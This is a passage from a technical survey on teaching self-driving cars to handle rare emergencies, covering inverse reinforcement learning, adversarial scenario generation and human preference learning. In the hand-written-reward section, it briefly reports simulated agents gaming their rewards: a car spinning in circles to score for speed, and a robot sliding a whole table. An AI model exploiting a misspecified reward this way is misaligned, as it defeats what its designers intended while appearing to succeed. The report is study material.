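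The developer can give the light collision and the dangerous swerve separate features. Neither appears in the recordings, so training lowers both weights. If the penalties are equal and each outcome belongs to one modelled response, both weights stop falling when the two responses are equally likely and so have equal rewards. The planner then scores bumping a car and risking a crash with a lorry equally. Unequal penalties would produce a ranking, but the recordings don't support one ranking over another.

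A worse result is possible if the model's alternatives don't include collisions. The expected and demonstrated numbers of collisions are then both zero, so the gradient is zero and the weight on collisions stays at its starting value, or wherever the developer's prior puts it. If that is zero, a planner will give collisions no penalty. Developers can cause this by accident when they limit the alternatives because summing over every possible drive takes too much computation. In the taxi study, Ziebart and colleagues compared each route only with "reasonably good paths", which made training faster and limited driving in circles. This was sensible for choosing routes, but in an emergency it would remove the drives that end in collisions, which the algorithm needs for comparison.

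A state can be missing from demonstrations because drivers avoid it or because it didn't come up. A driver on a busy road could cause a collision at almost any moment, so the absence of collisions is evidence that drivers dislike them. The absence of a cut-in at 20 metres mostly depends on what other people did, so it is no evidence of how a driver would want to respond to one.

### Many rewards fit the same driving

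Even unlimited recorded demonstrations might not determine the reward. Researchers call this the problem of *reward identifiability*, or how far behaviour determines the reward behind it. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so it fits every demonstration. Less trivial rewards cause the same problem, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the problem remains even with perfect information about how an optimal expert behaves.

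Some of the ambiguity arises because different rewards can make the same way of driving best. Suppose a second reward gives the car five extra points whenever it enters the left lane and takes five away when it leaves. If every trip starts and ends in the right lane, the extra points cancel and the best way to drive stays the same. *Potential shaping* generalizes this by giving each state a number and adding a reward that depends only on how this number is expected to change at the next step. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that one expert's behaviour leaves as many free choices in the reward as there are states. This is harmless while the car responds to its controls as it did in the recordings. On ice, the expected changes are different, so points that cancelled on a dry road may no longer cancel.

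A more serious problem for emergencies is that rewards can agree wherever the expert goes and differ everywhere else. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a family of methods that includes maximum-entropy IRL, that the expert's behaviour in a fixed environment determines the reward only up to potential shaping and changes in states the expert has zero probability of reaching. An expert who always acts optimally leaves many reachable states unvisited. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) says the reward in those states can "vary greatly, but not arbitrarily". It can't be so high that the expert should have gone there. Good driving therefore sets an upper limit on the reward for a crash but no lower limit. One reward could make the light collision ten times as bad as the swerve, another could do the reverse,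 and both could predict ordinary driving perfectly.

Maximum-entropy IRL avoids this problem in theory, because its model of the expert gives every action some probability. With infinite data, the recordings would therefore include every reachable state, including crashes. The theoretical guarantee depends on having those recordings, but a real archive is finite and, as the earlier calculation showed, can easily miss the rarest events.

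A developer choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations can pick one arbitrarily, prepare for the worst one, or average them. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) derives a formula for an average. For an expert who always acts optimally, the formula gives a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each visited state and 0 to every other action. In a state the expert never visited, the paper's algorithm gives every action the same reward, 1 divided by the number of actions, so if a car can brake, swerve or carry on, each action gets one third.

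A planner with this reward would still tend to return to recorded states, where it can earn 1 at every step. This helps when the car has drifted out of its lane. But when another car cuts in, the planner could choose a swerve that quickly returns the car to normal traffic over a light collision that ends the trip, regardless of the risk of injury. Lazzati and Metelli tested their method only on small grid worlds, where the resulting policies mostly replayed the expert's actions.

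Other recent methods rely on assumptions to resolve this ambiguity. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) requires a normalisation rule, such as fixing the reward of a chosen "anchor" action. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers a distribution of rewards instead of a single one, but its result still depends on the chosen prior, and the paper does not claim to recover a unique true reward.

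### Imitation inside a simulator

Some methods use a simulator to imitate the expert's overall driving behavior without first inferring a reward. In *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, the policy drives in closed loop while a second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the policy's state-action pairs from the expert's. The policy receives more reward when the discriminator classifies its driving as the expert's. Training alternates between the two networks until, ideally, the discriminator does no better than chance.

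If the expert produces a pair with frequency *p* and the policy produces it with frequency *q*, an ideal discriminator given equal amounts of driving from each estimates a probability of *p*/(*p* + *q*) that the pair came from the expert. The earlier figures for straddling the lane line, one step in 10,000 for human drivers and one in 500 for the policy, give an estimate of about 5%. The policy therefore gets little reward for straddling the line and learns to stay in its lane or return to it.

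GAIL treats the simulator as a black box, so the policy must learn by trial and error which actions raise its score. Model-based GAIL (MGAIL) adds a differentiable model of how the state responds to actions. The algorithm can then calculate how a small change in steering now would alter the discriminator's estimates several steps later, which gives a less noisy training signal. Waymo has trained and evaluated driving policies with MGAIL.

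Both methods reduce the drift caused by a policy's own actions, but they still train it to match the expert's distribution of states and actions. An event that makes up one step in a hundred million contributes almost nothing to the difference between the two distributions, so the policy can handle it badly and still match the expert's distribution almost exactly. The methods also don't distinguish among states the expert never enters, because the discriminator's ideal estimate is zero for both a light collision and a fatal one.

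Adding cut-ins to the simulator doesn't solve this on its own. If the human recordings contain hardly any cut-ins, the discriminator can use their presence to tell the policy's drives from the human ones, however well the policy responds. A fair comparison would require recordings of humans responding to similar cut-ins.

Ho and Ermon's benchmarks for GAIL are also among the easy ones that, as Spencer and colleagues found, plain behaviour cloning handles well.

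### Do newer methods generalise further?

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) shows that a learned reward can apply to objects that no demonstration contained, with help from a language model. The paper studies robot arms that learn household tasks. A person who keeps a coffee cup away from a laptop might mean "avoid laptops" or "keep liquids away from electronics", and both fit the demonstration. *GIFT* gives the language model the person's demonstrations together with less desirable movements in the same scenes, and asks it to infer the intention that explains the difference.

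When the robot later encounters a new object, the language model determines whether it matters for that intention. If it does, the system substitutes the corresponding object from training and evaluates the old linear maximum-entropy reward without retraining it. Under the intention "pack art supplies", for instance, modelling clay takes the place of a paintbrush.

Amin and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks and more than 50 unseen objects, measuring how often it correctly predicted which of two movements the person would prefer. They compared it with methods that matched objects by appearance, by the wording of their descriptions, or with a language model that was not given an inferred intention. Their method beat the next best by 20% on the two more complex tasks and by 7% on the two simpler ones. It also worked on a physical robot arm in two tasks.

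This weakens the objection to IRL when something new plays a familiar role. If the demonstrations include cars cutting in, a similar system might handle a motorcycle that does the same. It helps much less with outcomes nobody demonstrated, such as a fatal crash, because the recordings contain no counterpart to substitute. The system labels anything without a relevant counterpart as a distractor, which would be a dangerous default in an emergency. Amin and colleagues' error bound also grows as the new state becomes less like the training states. They acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the inferred intention and does not yet abstain when it is uncertain. Any judgement about the relative harm of two crashes would have to come from the language model.

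People can also show the robot bad states directly. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) let a person teach a missing feature by moving a robot arm from states where the feature is strong to states where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts with the arm above the laptop, where a good demonstration would never put it, and moves it away. The robot then adds the learned feature to its reward.

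Bobu and colleagues compared this method with a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL on 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the training data. Its reward was closer to the true one for every amount of data they tried. The IRL reward did not improve consistently with more demonstrations, even though each demonstration contained more states on average than each feature lesson. The tasks had known true rewards and simple features such as distance, and non-experts taught the features only in simulation. The severity of a crash may be much harder to teach this way.

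Ordinary demonstrations can also reveal more about the reward when they come from more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove, for experts whose choices include some randomness, that the reward can be identified up to a constant if the same reward guides behaviour in two sufficiently different environments. Recordings of the same people driving on dry roads and on ice might settle questions about how they trade speed against clearance that either set alone would leave open. The result assumes full knowledge of the behaviour in both environments, so a few icy drives without a near-crash would not be enough.

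A developer could get the missing contrast by putting people into simulated cut-ins, provided that those people care about a simulated collision as they would about a real one. People can also compare outcomes they have not demonstrated. Park and Collins (2026) learn a reward from such comparisons in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, though so far only with simulated users. For driving emergencies, both approaches require somebody to build the dangerous states first.

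## How are scenarios built to reach rare dangerous states?

The most direct way to give a car practice with cut-ins is to script them. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) defined three levels of detail that the car industry still uses for such scripts.

A *functional scenario* describes a situation in words that experts can discuss, such as "a slower car cuts in from the next lane of a motorway". A *logical scenario* replaces the words with measurable parameters and gives each one a range. A *concrete scenario* fixes a single value for every parameter. Simulators can run only concrete scenarios. To use one as a test, a developer must also specify how the automated car should behave.

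ASAM's *6.3 Scenario abstraction*, part of an industry standard for describing scenarios, adds an *abstract scenario* between the first two levels. An abstract scenario describes an intention, such as an aggressive cut-in by a large vehicle, in a formal language that software can expand into many concrete cases. Logical scenarios can also come from legal requirements. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that derived them for a lane-keeping system from a UN regulation.

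### The cut-in as a logical scenario

The motorway cut-in needs at least three parameters: the gap when the other car visibly starts to move over, the speed difference, and how hard the other car then brakes. If the gap ranges from 5 to 50 metres, the speed difference from 2 to 20 metres per second, and the braking from 0 to 4.5 metres per second squared, ten evenly spaced values for each give 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 concrete scenarios.

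Many of these cases would teach the car little. In 100 of them, the other car doesn't brake. If the automated car closes in at speed *v* and instantly brakes at 7.6 metres per second squared, it needs a gap of *v*²/15.2 to avoid a collision, or 6.6 metres at 10 metres per second. The model driver from UN Regulation 157 brakes equally hard but with delays, so it needs about 21 metres. By the same calculation, the model driver avoids a collision in 53 of the 100 cases, and even instant braking fails in 16. The other 31 are probably the most useful for training, because the car can still avoid a collision by braking, but only if it responds faster than the model driver.

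The number of cases grows tenfold with each new parameter. Adding road grip, lane width and the position of a lorry to the left would bring the total to a million, and ten parameters would make it ten billion. At ten seconds of simulation per case, one simulator running at normal speed would finish the original 1,000 cases in less than three hours, but ten billion would take about 3,200 years.

A developer can use fewer values. Three values for each of ten parameters give 59,049 cases, which take about a week to simulate. But the three gaps would then be 5, 27.5 and 50 metres. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second with no braking by the other car, the first gap is too short for braking to help and the other two are easy. The grid would skip the instructive cases, which have gaps between 6.6 and 21 metres.

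Some parameter combinations are also physically impossible. In ASAM's example, a car that drives at 5 km/h for two seconds covers 2.8 metres, so a script can't independently pick a different distance. Menzel and colleagues therefore let developers add conditions that link parameters, and give each parameter's range a probability distribution. With realistic probabilities, the scenarios resemble real traffic, but most of the sampled cut-ins are harmless again.

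Even a very fine grid leaves out whatever the developer did not turn into a parameter. If the parameters don't include a motorcycle hidden behind the other car, none of the ten billion cases will have one.

### Altering a recorded drive

Some methods start with a recording of a human drive, because it supplies a real road and real traffic, and then move the automated car off the path that the human drove. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early example, ChauffeurNet, whose developers shifted the car from the recorded path and synthesised cases where it collided or left the road, so that the policy would learn to recover. The more recent SimScale also renders what the car's cameras would have seen from the new position, so a policy that works directly from images can train on the altered drive.

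Li and colleagues use a similar idea to create examples just on either side of the line between safe and unsafe. Their algorithm measures how much room the human driver left to the edge of the road or the car ahead. It then gradually bends or advances the recorded path, reaching the full displacement after ten metres, and looks for the smallest displacement that produces a chosen result. For the car ahead, the chosen results are one near-miss with half a metre to spare and three contacts with overlaps of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 metre.

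The algorithm measures these distances after a simulated controller has tried to follow the new path, because the controller can smooth out a displacement of a few centimetres. The examples train a network that scores possible paths, so a path that ends in contact serves as a labelled mistake rather than an action to copy.

These methods mostly create dangerous states that the automated car causes itself, since everyone else drives as they did in the recording and no new car cuts in. The unchanged traffic can also become unrealistic. In the benchmark that Li and colleagues use, other road users don't react to the automated car, so a driver behind it would not slow down if it braked unexpectedly.

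### Steering other cars towards a collision

To create a dangerous state that the automated car didn't cause, a scenario has to change what other road users do. Developers can script this change by hand, but the scripts often don't adapt to the car's policy. If the automated car slows down earlier than the developer expected, the scripted car may cut in harmlessly far ahead. *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) instead uses an algorithm to adjust the other cars' behavior until the automated car crashes.

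The algorithm can change each car's steering and acceleration at every time step. With four other cars and 80 steps, this makes 640 adjustable numbers, far too many for a grid search. The algorithm first simulates ordinary traffic with the policy driving the automated car, then computes a score. The score falls as the nearest car gets closer to the automated car, and rises if the other cars come too close to each other or leave the road. Using a simple mathematical model of vehicle motion, the algorithm calculates how a small change in each number would affect the score. It then adjusts all the numbers to lower the score and simulates the scene again.

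The policy can react to each new version of the scenario, so every resulting crash is one that this policy failed to avoid. However, the algorithm calculates the adjustments without accounting for how they would change the policy's reaction. This makes the calculation less exact, but it greatly reduces the computation needed and lets the method work with policies that use rendered camera images. In CARLA, the method produced collisions with a 20% higher success rate than search methods that don't use gradients.

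Its main weakness is that the cost function captures little about why people crash. A simulated driver can swerve at the automated car for no reason, as long as the driver stays on the road and avoids the other simulated cars. Hanselmann and colleagues acknowledge that realism depends on the terms a developer includes in the cost function. To remove impossible scenarios before training, they keep only those that a rule-based expert gets through safely.

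Another method, closed-loop adversarial training (CAT), chooses among movements that already look plausible. According to *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a trajectory-prediction network proposes several paths for one other car, and CAT selects the one that comes closest to a collision, based on how the automated car drove in earlier runs. The automated car then trains in the resulting scene, and CAT uses its new behaviour when making the next selection.

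Each proposed path may be plausible on its own, but always choosing the most dangerous one makes the traffic as a whole too aggressive, a criticism Stoler and colleagues make of CAT. The path also stays fixed once a run begins, so the other car can't respond if the automated car does something new.

### Using real crashes as a guide

Stoler and colleagues use real crashes to select dangerous movements. They began with about 1,000 surveillance videos and discarded those with poor images, too little lead-up to the crash or an unavoidable collision, which left about 144 scenes. Software estimated the vehicles' paths from the video, and the researchers labelled the behaviour of 385 people involved.

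Of 403 labelled manoeuvres, 234 made the situation safer, mostly through braking or swerving that simulated crashes often leave out. People who had contributed to a crash or were about to be hit often still tried to reduce the damage.

A neural network then turns each movement into a point in a 16-dimensional space, with similar behaviour placed close together. It learns first from a large archive of ordinary driving, in which a formula labels each movement as safe, neutral or unsafe. The formula compares what the driver did with what would have happened if they had continued at the same speed. Training on the 144 crash scenes then refines the network.

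To build a scenario, a generator proposes 32 paths for the other car. The algorithm keeps the six that come closest to the automated car's earlier paths, then picks the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour. Stoler and colleagues put this selection rule into CAT and SEAL, a related method in which the other car can react during the run.

The generated scenes contained more near-misses and glancing collisions, but the evidence that individual movements became more realistic is mixed. The measured difference between the other cars' accelerations and recorded ones fell from 0.160 to 0.117 for SEAL and only from 0.291 to 0.281 for CAT. The measure for turning movements hardly changed.

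The method is also limited to learning from crashes filmed by fixed cameras, and the paths it extracts from the video are approximate. The crashes influence the choice among 32 candidates but do not create new ones, so an unusual movement can appear only if the generator has already produced it as a candidate.

### Searching near the limit of what a car can avoid

In the three-parameter grid, 31 of the 100 cases in which the other car did not brake lay between the model driver's limit and the physical limit. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches directly for this kind of case, where some combination of braking and steering would prevent a crash but the policy under test still fails.

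One algorithm uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary, a second policy that controls the other road users. One score estimates how likely the automated car is to crash, based on collisions in earlier runs. A second score measures whether a crash is still physically avoidable. The adversary normally learns to increase the risk. When a crash is unavoidable or about to become so, it instead learns to give the car a way to avoid it.

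The second score starts from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of safe-distance formulas from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Those formulas allow for a reaction time and assume cautious braking. Ruan and colleagues remove both allowances to find the physical limit. In the cut-in, let the automated car's speed be *v*₁ and its maximum braking *b*₁, and let the other car's speed and braking be *v*₂ and *b*₂. If the speeds become equal before the other car stops, the smallest safe gap is

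(*v*₁ − *v*₂)²/(2(*b*₁ − *b*₂)).

With speeds of 30 and 20 metres per second and maximum braking of 7.6, this gives 6.6 metres if the other car does not brake and 10.9 metres if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If the other car stops first, the smallest safe gap is the difference between the two stopping distances:

*v*₁²/(2*b*₁) − *v*₂²/(2*b*₂).

If the other car brakes at 6, this gives 25.9 metres. Ruan and colleagues always use the larger result of the two formulas, here 31.3 metres. Their braking limit would therefore count some avoidable cut-ins as unavoidable, although the final score also gives credit for room to swerve.

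Across eight types of traffic situation, 89.3% of ScenePilot's runs ended in a collision, compared with 83.1% for the next best method. These figures partly reflect how little information the tested policies received. Each policy's only inputs were the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its rate of turning, and whether a vehicle was in front. It could not detect a car moving over from the next lane until that car counted as being in front, so it lacked the information to avoid the crash, even though avoiding it may have been physically possible.

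A second test included policies with better information. Ruan and colleagues built 100 left-turn scenarios against CARLA's autopilot and replayed them with seven driving systems. On average, 49% of the runs ended in a collision, compared with 38% for KING's scenarios. But the difficulty depended heavily on the driving system. The autopilot collided in 11% of its runs, and one of the four-number policies collided in 88%.

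Ruan and colleagues list two further limitations. Their experiments use fixed base routes, so most of the variety occurs in a short period around the conflict. They also select scenes using one substitute policy, so the selection may favour that policy's particular weaknesses.

### Starting from a policy's failures

A crash shows that a policy failed, but the cause may be late recognition of a hazard, indecisive steering or something else. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tries to find the cause first and then build scenarios around it.

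One system runs the policy in a simulator and checks each frame for warning signs: whether the parts of the image that influenced the policy were relevant to driving, how uncertain the policy was, and how abruptly its controls changed. It groups suspicious frames into short sequences, and a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, writes a diagnosis of each sequence. A language model then plans a new scenario to provoke the same weakness. For example, if a policy reacts too late to an oncoming vehicle, the new scenarios vary the closing speed and require a decisive swerve.

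The diagnosis is useful only if it identifies what drove the policy's decision. Do and colleagues tested this on a sequence of 13 frames by hiding the image regions that their system had marked as important. This clearly changed the policy's steering, while hiding random regions made almost no difference. The result supports the first step, marking the important regions, in one sequence, but does not test the written diagnosis.

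The system also checks that the simulator can run each scenario, that the movements are physically possible and that the surrounding traffic obeys the rules. The traffic-rule check makes it easier to attribute a crash to the policy, but if applied strictly, it would also exclude a driver who runs a red light. Do and colleagues include a wrong-way driver among their test scenes, so they can't be applying the check strictly everywhere.

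Failure-based methods work only after the policy has failed. If no simulated run has included a cut-in on a wet road, there is no such failure to diagnose. Mobileye says it also builds scenarios from its driving system's weaknesses, using two tools called Meteor and Genario.

### Generating the sensor data

Many of these methods mainly determine where vehicles move. A car that drives from camera images also needs images of the scene, including details such as spray on the lens or a lorry that hides the car behind it. Developers can render these images with a conventional simulator, reconstruct them from a recording, or generate them with a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how a scene and its sensor data will develop.

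World models could generate scenes for which no suitable recording or hand-built simulation exists. Waymo presented its Waymo World Model in February 2026 but published no benchmark results with it, so outsiders can't judge how often the generated scenes follow real physics or driving behaviour. For example, a scene with a convincing wet road is of limited use if the cars brake as they would on a dry one.

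### How the methods compare

| Method | Realism | Check that a crash is avoidable | Main cost | Main human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter grid | Depends on the ranges and their links | Only if the developer adds one | Number of combinations | Parameters, ranges and spacing |
| Altered recording | Real road, but traffic may not react | The original drive provides a safe reference | Low for paths, higher with new images | Direction and size of the change |
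| Optimised traffic | Often too aggressive | A rule-based expert in KING | Repeated simulation against the policy | Terms and weights in the cost |
| Crash-guided selection | Gentler collisions, with mixed evidence on movement | No separate check on generated scenes | Processing and labelling videos | Which videos to keep and how to label them |
| Boundary search | Models physical limits but not drivers' motives | A physical score | Training the adversary | Base routes, physical limits and thresholds |
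| Failure diagnosis | Physical and traffic-rule checks | Traffic rules screen out some unavoidable crashes | Simulation and several AI models | Warning signs and failure categories |
| World model | Potentially realistic images, uncertain behaviour | Needs a separate check | Training and running a large model | Training data and requested scenes |

None of these studies compares all the methods on a single measure of efficiency, so the table can't rank them that way. A grid is probably enough for a few well-understood parameters. Search methods become more attractive as the number of parameters grows, but their results depend more than a grid's on the policy they were run against.

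Searching for crashes also discards information about frequency. A logical scenario can include the probability of each gap and speed, if somebody has measured them. The collisions KING finds show that the policy can fail, but not how often real drivers would cause them. A developer who trains on these collisions without correcting for frequency may teach the car to drive as if hostile traffic were common.

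Automation doesn't remove human choice either, and may only make it harder to notice. KING penalises other cars for leaving the road, because this looks implausible. Stoler and colleagues don't count it against a scene's realism, because vehicles often leave the road in real crashes. The developer's choice here can determine whether the car being trained ever practises avoiding a vehicle that swerves onto the verge and comes back.

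To decide whether a crash is avoidable, Ruan and colleagues test whether any manoeuvre could physically prevent it, while Hanselmann and colleagues test whether their rule-based expert can prevent it. If that expert never swerves, their check will discard every cut-in that requires swerving.

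## Who supplies the right behaviour in a constructed emergency?

Unlike a recording of a human drive, a constructed scenario doesn't include a response, so the developer has to get one elsewhere. A person can drive the simulated car through the cut-in, or watch several possible responses and judge them. A planner with full knowledge of the simulation can calculate a response. The developer can also write a reward and let the policy learn from it by trial and error. The choice of source matters most in cases like the motorway cut-in, where every possible response is bad.

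### Driving the simulated car

People can demonstrate how to handle a constructed emergency by driving through it in a simulator. A developer can use these demonstrations for behaviour cloning, or use DAgger to have people correct the policy in the states it reaches. Either way, the result depends on whether people drive in a simulator as they would on the road.

A simulator has *absolute validity* if measurements such as speed and braking match those from real driving. It has *relative validity* if a change in conditions has the same effect in the simulator and on the road, even though the measurements differ. *Beyond Basics* gives the example of alcohol, which might affect driving the same way in both. Relative validity is enough to study the effect of alcohol, but a policy that copies braking from a simulator needs absolute validity or a reliable correction. According to *Correspondence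 between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, the available evidence suggests that simulators have only limited absolute validity.

Gemonet, Bougard and colleagues (2021), in *Car drivers coping with hazardous events in real versus simulated situations*, compared how drivers handled a mild emergency in a real car and in a simulator. They had 41 people drive laps at a steady speed, and twice sent a gym ball one metre wide across the road just ahead of the car. Twenty-eight drivers did the test in a real car on a closed track and a few weeks later in a moving simulator. The other 13 drove only in the simulator.

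While people held their speed, the simulator matched the real car in driving and physiological measurements. When the gym ball appeared, people braked 20% more often in the simulator, and signs of acute stress, such as a heart rate five beats per minute higher, occurred only in the real car. A simulator that reproduces ordinary driving well can therefore still mislead about emergencies. The size of the error may differ on a motorway, since a gym ball is much less threatening than a lorry.

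Drivers also differ in how they respond to emergencies. Gemonet and colleagues report that, across studies where the car ahead brakes suddenly, the share of drivers who only braked ranged from 15% to 85%. Even with a perfect simulator, the developer would have to decide whose response to copy.

### Calculating the response

A planner inside the simulation isn't affected by fear and can try thousands of manoeuvres, but it may use information that the car can't get. Suppose five in every hundred neighbouring cars will cut in, and nothing visible distinguishes them beforehand. A planner with access to their scripts brakes early for those five, at 6 metres per second squared. A policy that receives only camera images can't distinguish them. If training minimises its squared error, it will learn to brake at 0.3 metres per second squared for all hundred cars, which is too weak to help with the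 five and unnecessary for the other 95.

The developer can avoid this by restricting the planner to what the car's sensors could have detected. The planner still needs a reward to rank outcomes.

Writing that reward by hand often goes wrong. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites two examples from simulation. A car rewarded for maintaining a high speed on a motorway learned to spin in circles, and a robot that was supposed to slide a block across a table slid the whole table instead.

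The reward for the cut-in has to compare harms. In the earlier example, braking leads to a light collision, while swerving has a 50% chance of hitting a lorry at high speed. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for the light collision and *L* points for the crash with the lorry. The average penalty is then 1 for braking and 0.5*L* for swerving, so the planner brakes if *L* is greater than 2 and swerves if it is smaller. If *L* is written by hand, at least anyone can read it and object to it.

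### Learning from comparisons

A developer can also estimate *L* by asking people which of two responses they prefer. This is called *preference learning*. It usually assumes that people tend to choose the response with the higher reward but sometimes make mistakes. If responses A and B have rewards *R*(A) and *R*(B), the probability of choosing A is

*P*(A) = exp(*βR*(A))/(exp(*βR*(A)) + exp(*βR*(B))) = 1/(1 + exp(−*β*(*R*(A) − *R*(B)))).

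This is the *logistic choice model*. The number *β* describes how consistent people are. At zero they choose at random, and when *β* is large they almost always choose the better response. With *β* = 1, the formula is the same as in maximum-entropy IRL, except that the person chooses between two drives instead of all possible ones. A person can also directly compare the light collision with the dangerous swerve, two responses that IRL could not rank.

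Suppose the developer considers two values of *L* equally likely: a crash with the lorry is either twice or ten times as bad as the light collision. With *β* = 1, a person who thinks it is twice as bad chooses braking 50% of the time, because both responses lose 1 point. A person who thinks it is ten times as bad chooses braking 98% of the time, because braking loses 1 point and the other response loses 5.

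If the person chooses braking, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the higher value from 50% to 0.98/(0.98 + 0.5), or 66%. Five such answers raise it to 97%. A single answer of swerving lowers it from 50% to about 3%, because somebody with the higher value would hardly ever choose to swerve. The calculation treats the answers as independent, but a person who misjudges the lorry's speed in the video will repeat the mistake in all five answers.

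The result also depends on *β*. With *β* = 0.2, the 98% falls to 69%, so each answer is much weaker evidence. A developer who assumes too high a value will trust careless answers too much.

### Choosing a useful question

Some questions reveal much more than others. The developer can change the risk of swerving by moving the lorry, and can then compare the questions by their *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about *L*. In the example, the uncertainty starts at one bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. Another measure, the *volume removed*, is the share of the current belief that the less useful of the two answers would eliminate on average.

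| Question | Chance of choosing braking if *L* = 2 | Chance if *L* = 10 | Information gain | Volume removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve has a 5% chance of hitting the lorry | 29% | 38% | 0.006 bits | 0.33 |
| Swerve has a 50% chance | 50% | 98% | 0.26 bits | 0.26 |
| Swerve is certain to hit the lorry | 73% | over 99% | 0.15 bits | 0.13 |
| Two identical responses | 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 0.50 |

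The question with a 50% risk is about 40 times as informative as the one with a 5% risk. If the lorry is far away, people with either value of *L* will often prefer to swerve, so their answers are little help in working out which value they hold. The volume measure gives its highest score to a choice between two identical responses, because it scores a question higher when the answer is harder to predict, even if the person is only guessing.

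Palan and colleagues use the volume measure in DemPref, which combines demonstrations with comparisons. The person first demonstrates the task, and an IRL method uses the demonstration to narrow down the possible rewards. Comparisons then refine the estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the search for questions can settle on uninformative pairs. In an extended version, the person can also choose the original demonstration or an earlier favourite, so at least one option is reasonably good.

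In a simple driving simulation with artificial users, one demonstration followed by ten comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone. But in a simulated robot-arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to give, starting with three demonstrations was worse than starting with one.

Palan and colleagues also had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used IRL with five demonstrations, and DemPref with one demonstration and 15 comparison questions, which took about 45 seconds each to generate. The researchers then tested the learned rewards with the objects in different positions. The IRL reward often put so much weight on avoiding the block that the robot didn't try to reach a goal near it. Participants significantly preferred the DemPref robot's performance and would rather use that system again, but they did not rate it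 as easier to use.

For a car, demonstrations could show how people trade speed against comfort, which would leave the comparisons free to deal with collisions.

*CRED*, by Tung, Kumar and colleagues, uses information gain and also varies the environment, as the example did with the lorry's position. The algorithm draws several possible rewards from its current belief, plans the best behaviour under each, and finds the most informative pair to compare. It repeats this in different environments. People then compare the most informative pair overall. Planning the behaviours avoids showing people random movements that nobody would want and that are harder to judge.

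Tung and colleagues had 25 participants answer six questions for each task and method. One task was to carry coffee across a table without passing over electronics, and the other was to plan a delivery route that avoided asphalt roads. They measured the correlation between the learned reward and the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match. Their method had a median of 0.97 for the table task and 0.78 for the delivery task. A method that compared random movements in random environments reached 0.75 and 0.57, and one that stayed in a single environment reached 0.51 and 0.38. The differences were statistically significant, except the one between their method and the random method on the table task.

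The participants had been told which behaviour to prefer. The study therefore shows that the method can recover a known preference from a few answers, but not that people have stable preferences about difficult cases. An instruction to avoid asphalt is also much simpler than a choice between two crashes.

### Asking before the danger arises

A person can judge dangerous behaviour before the agent tries it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposes ReQueST, a method that uses a learned model of the world to generate imaginary behaviour. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the labels train a reward model.

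The method generates four kinds of behaviour. The first is behaviour for which several versions of the reward model predict different rewards, and the second is behaviour unlike any that the person has already labelled. The third is the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, which can reveal that the model is wrongly rewarding something bad. The fourth is the behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, which is meant to provide more examples of danger.

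Reddy and colleagues tested this in a small navigation task with a trap in one corner. During training the agent started in the opposite corner, so it almost never came near the trap. In the final test it started close by. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that used human feedback only on states the agent had visited failed in 75% of tests.

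All the users in these experiments were computer programs that knew the correct labels. The world model also needs training data. Reddy and colleagues used random movements, which could themselves be dangerous, though they suggest that safe demonstrations and records of past failures could be used instead. A model trained mostly on safe driving may predict crashes badly, and people would then be judging outcomes that could not happen.

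The three labels are also too coarse for the cut-in. A light collision and a fatal crash would both count as unsafe and get the same reward. Reddy and colleagues note that comparisons could replace the labels. People could then say which of the two is worse.

### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Comparisons and demonstrations can give different answers even in normal traffic. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive in a simulator and return later as passengers. Each student experienced an aggressive style, a defensive style, another participant's style and their own, without knowing that any of them was theirs.

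On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own, but the difference was significant in only two of the four individual tasks. When changing lanes around a slow car, they preferred a less defensive style on average, because several had driven more cautiously than the cars they were offered.

Participants also often misjudged their own driving. In each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify the style that actually was. A later simulator study, *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), also found that only some people preferred their own style, while most preferred a passive one that adapted to traffic.

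These studies are a reason to doubt that demonstrations show what people want, but they are about comfort and caution in everyday driving. They don't show whether someone who would instinctively swerve in an emergency would, on reflection, prefer the car to brake.

### Ratings of rare scenes at Waymo

Waymo has collected human judgements of more difficult situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 4,021 driving segments from situations that make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. For a critical moment in a segment, a prediction model generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds. Software reduces these to a small, varied set, and trained raters choose three and score them from 0 to 10.

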